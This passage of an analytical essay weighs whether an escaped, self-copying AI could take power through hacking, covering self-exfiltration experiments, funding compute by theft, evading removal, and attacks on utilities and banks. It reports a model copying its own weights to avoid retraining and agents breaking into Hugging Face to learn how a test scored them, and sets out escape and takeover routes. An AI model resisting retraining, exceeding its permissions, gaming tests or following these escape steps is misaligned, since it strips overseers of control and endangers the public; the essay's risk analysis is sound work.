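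Researchers told the models what to do in these experiments, so the results measure ability. There is less evidence about whether a model would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after being trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. They also say that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

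An agent might still copy itself to get a task done, even with no wish to survive. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scoring them, and an agent with a long task might similarly install a second copy of itself to finish sooner. This is speculation, but Claude and OpenAI's agents have already shown the disregard for permission it would require.

### What an organization without AI could supply

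A hospital's billing computers and most machines in a waterworks or town hall could not run a leading AI model, but they could still be useful to a model running elsewhere.

The simplest use of a hijacked machine is to pass traffic through it so that the traffic seems to come from there, as OpenAI's agents did with an outsider's account. The machine needs hardly any computing power for this. A botnet, or network of hijacked devices, called Kimwolf had taken over more than 1.8 million Android devices by 2025, according to Cybernews. Owning such a device, for example a television box, does not mean that the owner has adopted AI.

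Stolen credentials and data may be more useful to an attacker than the organization's own computers. An employee's password might open a cloud account that the attacker could use to rent chips the organization doesn't own. Customer records help with fraud, and a supplier's login may lead into larger companies. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to enter through neglected systems like these and then move to more sensitive ones.

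Ordinary organizations also have money that an AI could steal. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply needs to succeed only rarely. In an invented example, an agent that attacked 10,000 small businesses and stole $5,000 each from 0.1% of them would collect $50,000, enough to rent one of the cheaper chips at $2 an hour for almost three years. The example ignores the difficulty of collecting the money, but it shows how a model could pay for computers by stealing from organizations whose own computers could never run it.

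Finally, a victim might give the attacker leverage. A waterworks has little money to steal, but its town can't do without it for long, so its managers might pay or cooperate to get the plant back.

### Getting rid of the copies

A self-copying model spreads only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At the 6% success rate of Qwen's third generation, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor. In Palisade's tests, a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take less than a day. Intruders in Mandiant's cases typically went unnoticed for two weeks. A copy would therefore probably have enough time to replicate, but it might not find enough vulnerable servers with the right chips.

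Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defenses, doubts that an AI could copy itself to other machines unnoticed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he describes the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases" and says that moving 100 gigabytes for every new victim would be very noticeable. The larger Qwen model would take more than five hours to transfer over a connection of 50 megabits per second.

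Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI. Both points seem right, but they apply to different places. In a county hospital, the transfer would stand out to anyone monitoring the network, but the hospital probably couldn't run the model. A data center full of suitable chips could run it, and the transfer might look like normal work there.

Owners of television boxes don't monitor their network traffic. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a model running on such devices might take days to double its number of copies. If doubling took three days, a single copy could spread within about two months to as many devices as Kimwolf had. The number of copies would stop growing if owners cleaned or unplugged half the infected devices every three days, which is hard to imagine when they see nothing wrong. Internet providers could do more by blocking the traffic, and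 so could manufacturers that still release fixes.

An escape onto cheap devices could therefore be very hard to reverse but not especially dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this point about self-copying systems in general, some of which might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. It treats a dangerous model that can also copy itself as a much greater concern. It argues that such a model could very likely run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors, because leading models are fairly small files.

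### Holding a power company or a bank

Suppose an AI has spread beyond its developer's control and breaks into a power company. It can cut off electricity, damage equipment and threaten to do both again. Keeping control of the company is much harder because the staff, unlike the AI, can physically reach the equipment.

Human hackers have taken control of a system and then been unable to keep it. On December 23, 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that the companies used to control substations remotely. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that the control centers were still not fully working more than two months after the attack.

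Disconnecting systems as a precaution can disrupt service and give attackers leverage. When ransomware reached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the criminals never controlled the company's fuel pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Drivers in the southeastern United States faced shortages, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Manual work also depends on having enough people. For example, if a region had 480 technicians who could run a waterworks by hand, and each plant needed eight to cover every shift, they could keep 60 plants going. If an attack disabled 100 plants at once, 40 would have nobody to run them, even though any one plant could have recovered easily if attacked alone. An AI that can attack many targets simultaneously is therefore more likely to exhaust the supply of technicians than a team of human hackers, who have to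 choose which targets to attack.

After a break-in, a bank can stop making payments, restore its records from a backup, and ask other banks to return money, though it can't process millions of payments by hand. In February 2016, thieves used the international payment system to request $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account in New York. Other banks stopped most of the transfers, and Bangladesh recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka. Another $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it was still missing years later. Access to a bank can make an intruder rich, but the bank's power over the economy depends on other institutions accepting its instructions.

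These cases involved human attackers with limited aims, so they don't rule out a worse outcome. They do show that to take over by hacking, an AI would need to do damage faster than people could repair it, or make disconnecting so harmful that people chose to leave the AI in place.

### Whether hacking could be enough for a takeover

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. They make one of the fullest recent arguments that AI could take over. Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, leading to billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more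 cleverly. He thinks large numbers of such agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%.

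Hacking is only one of the advantages he relies on, along with politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. This answers part of the objection about circuit breakers, since an AI with robots or human allies could stop an engineer from reaching the substation. It also means his argument doesn't show that hacking alone would be enough.

Why the two escalations didn't happen is also a large part of what has to be explained. Without them, fairly ordinary measures were enough to end the attack. Christiano's side can answer that the agents weren't trying to stay, and that agents that expected resistance might have hidden better.

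A narrower argument relies on escape alone. Air and colleagues write that once copies are running on many machines with many owners, no single off switch remains. The copies could then take as long as they needed to gather money and computers. They might also become more capable than the model that first escaped, by switching to better open-weight models as developers released them. This is the best reply to the observation that today's small models could do little harm.

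Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposing view that good security can keep a capable AI from gaining power. The Ukrainian blackout and ordinary experience with computer crime support this view. Sourbut says crime and malware already do trillions of dollars of damage a year, which is still largely manageable. An escaped open-weight model would also face defenders with newer models and much more computing power.

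That last advantage disappears if the best model escapes from the company that made it. The defenders' tools might then be copies of the same model, with the same faults. Even against a weaker model, defenders must be willing to act. Shutting down a large part of the internet or the power supply might stop an AI, but a government could hesitate for weeks over whether the danger justified the disruption.

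The arguments against a takeover by hacking are stronger for the models of 2026 than for the models Christiano expects. The known break-ins gave agents temporary access that people could withdraw, and nothing in them suggests that access to computers alone can overcome people who can work without those computers. Whether that remains true will depend on how many people can still work without them and on what else AI systems can do.

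### How much depends on wide adoption

AI does not have to be a large part of the economy to cause great damage; the NotPetya malware caused it with no economic role at all. But some steps towards a takeover depend much more than others on AI spreading through ordinary organizations.

| Step | Does it need wide adoption? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into organizations | No |
| Obtaining a model's weights | No, if a developer has published them |
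| Finding computers to run a capable model | Partly, because demand for AI pays for the chips |
| Getting money | No |
| Surviving removal | Partly, because AI traffic stands out less where it is common |
| Holding infrastructure against people | Mostly, unless the AI has robots or human allies |

Computers are a mixed case because a few companies own many of the suitable ones. Most US businesses were still not using AI in spring 2026, while AI developers were running some of the largest data centers ever built. Investors pay for much of that capacity because they hope more businesses will adopt AI. Christiano's argument also starts inside these companies, where AI would speed up its own development. That could happen while most offices still worked as they had ten years earlier.

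Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, a model might still escape next year. Their forecast is more reassuring about whether a break-in leads to loss of control, because a country is hard to coerce when its waterworks, banks and power companies still have people who can run them. As organizations hand that work to AI and stop training anyone to do it, disconnecting the AI becomes more disruptive, and a break-in that people could once have waited out becomes harder to reverse.

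Whether or not it uses AI, a utility can partly protect itself by keeping staff who know the manual procedures and having them practice. But it can't do this for its suppliers. A waterworks with trained operators will still run short of treatment chemicals if its supplier's software fails and the supplier can no longer dispatch trucks without it.
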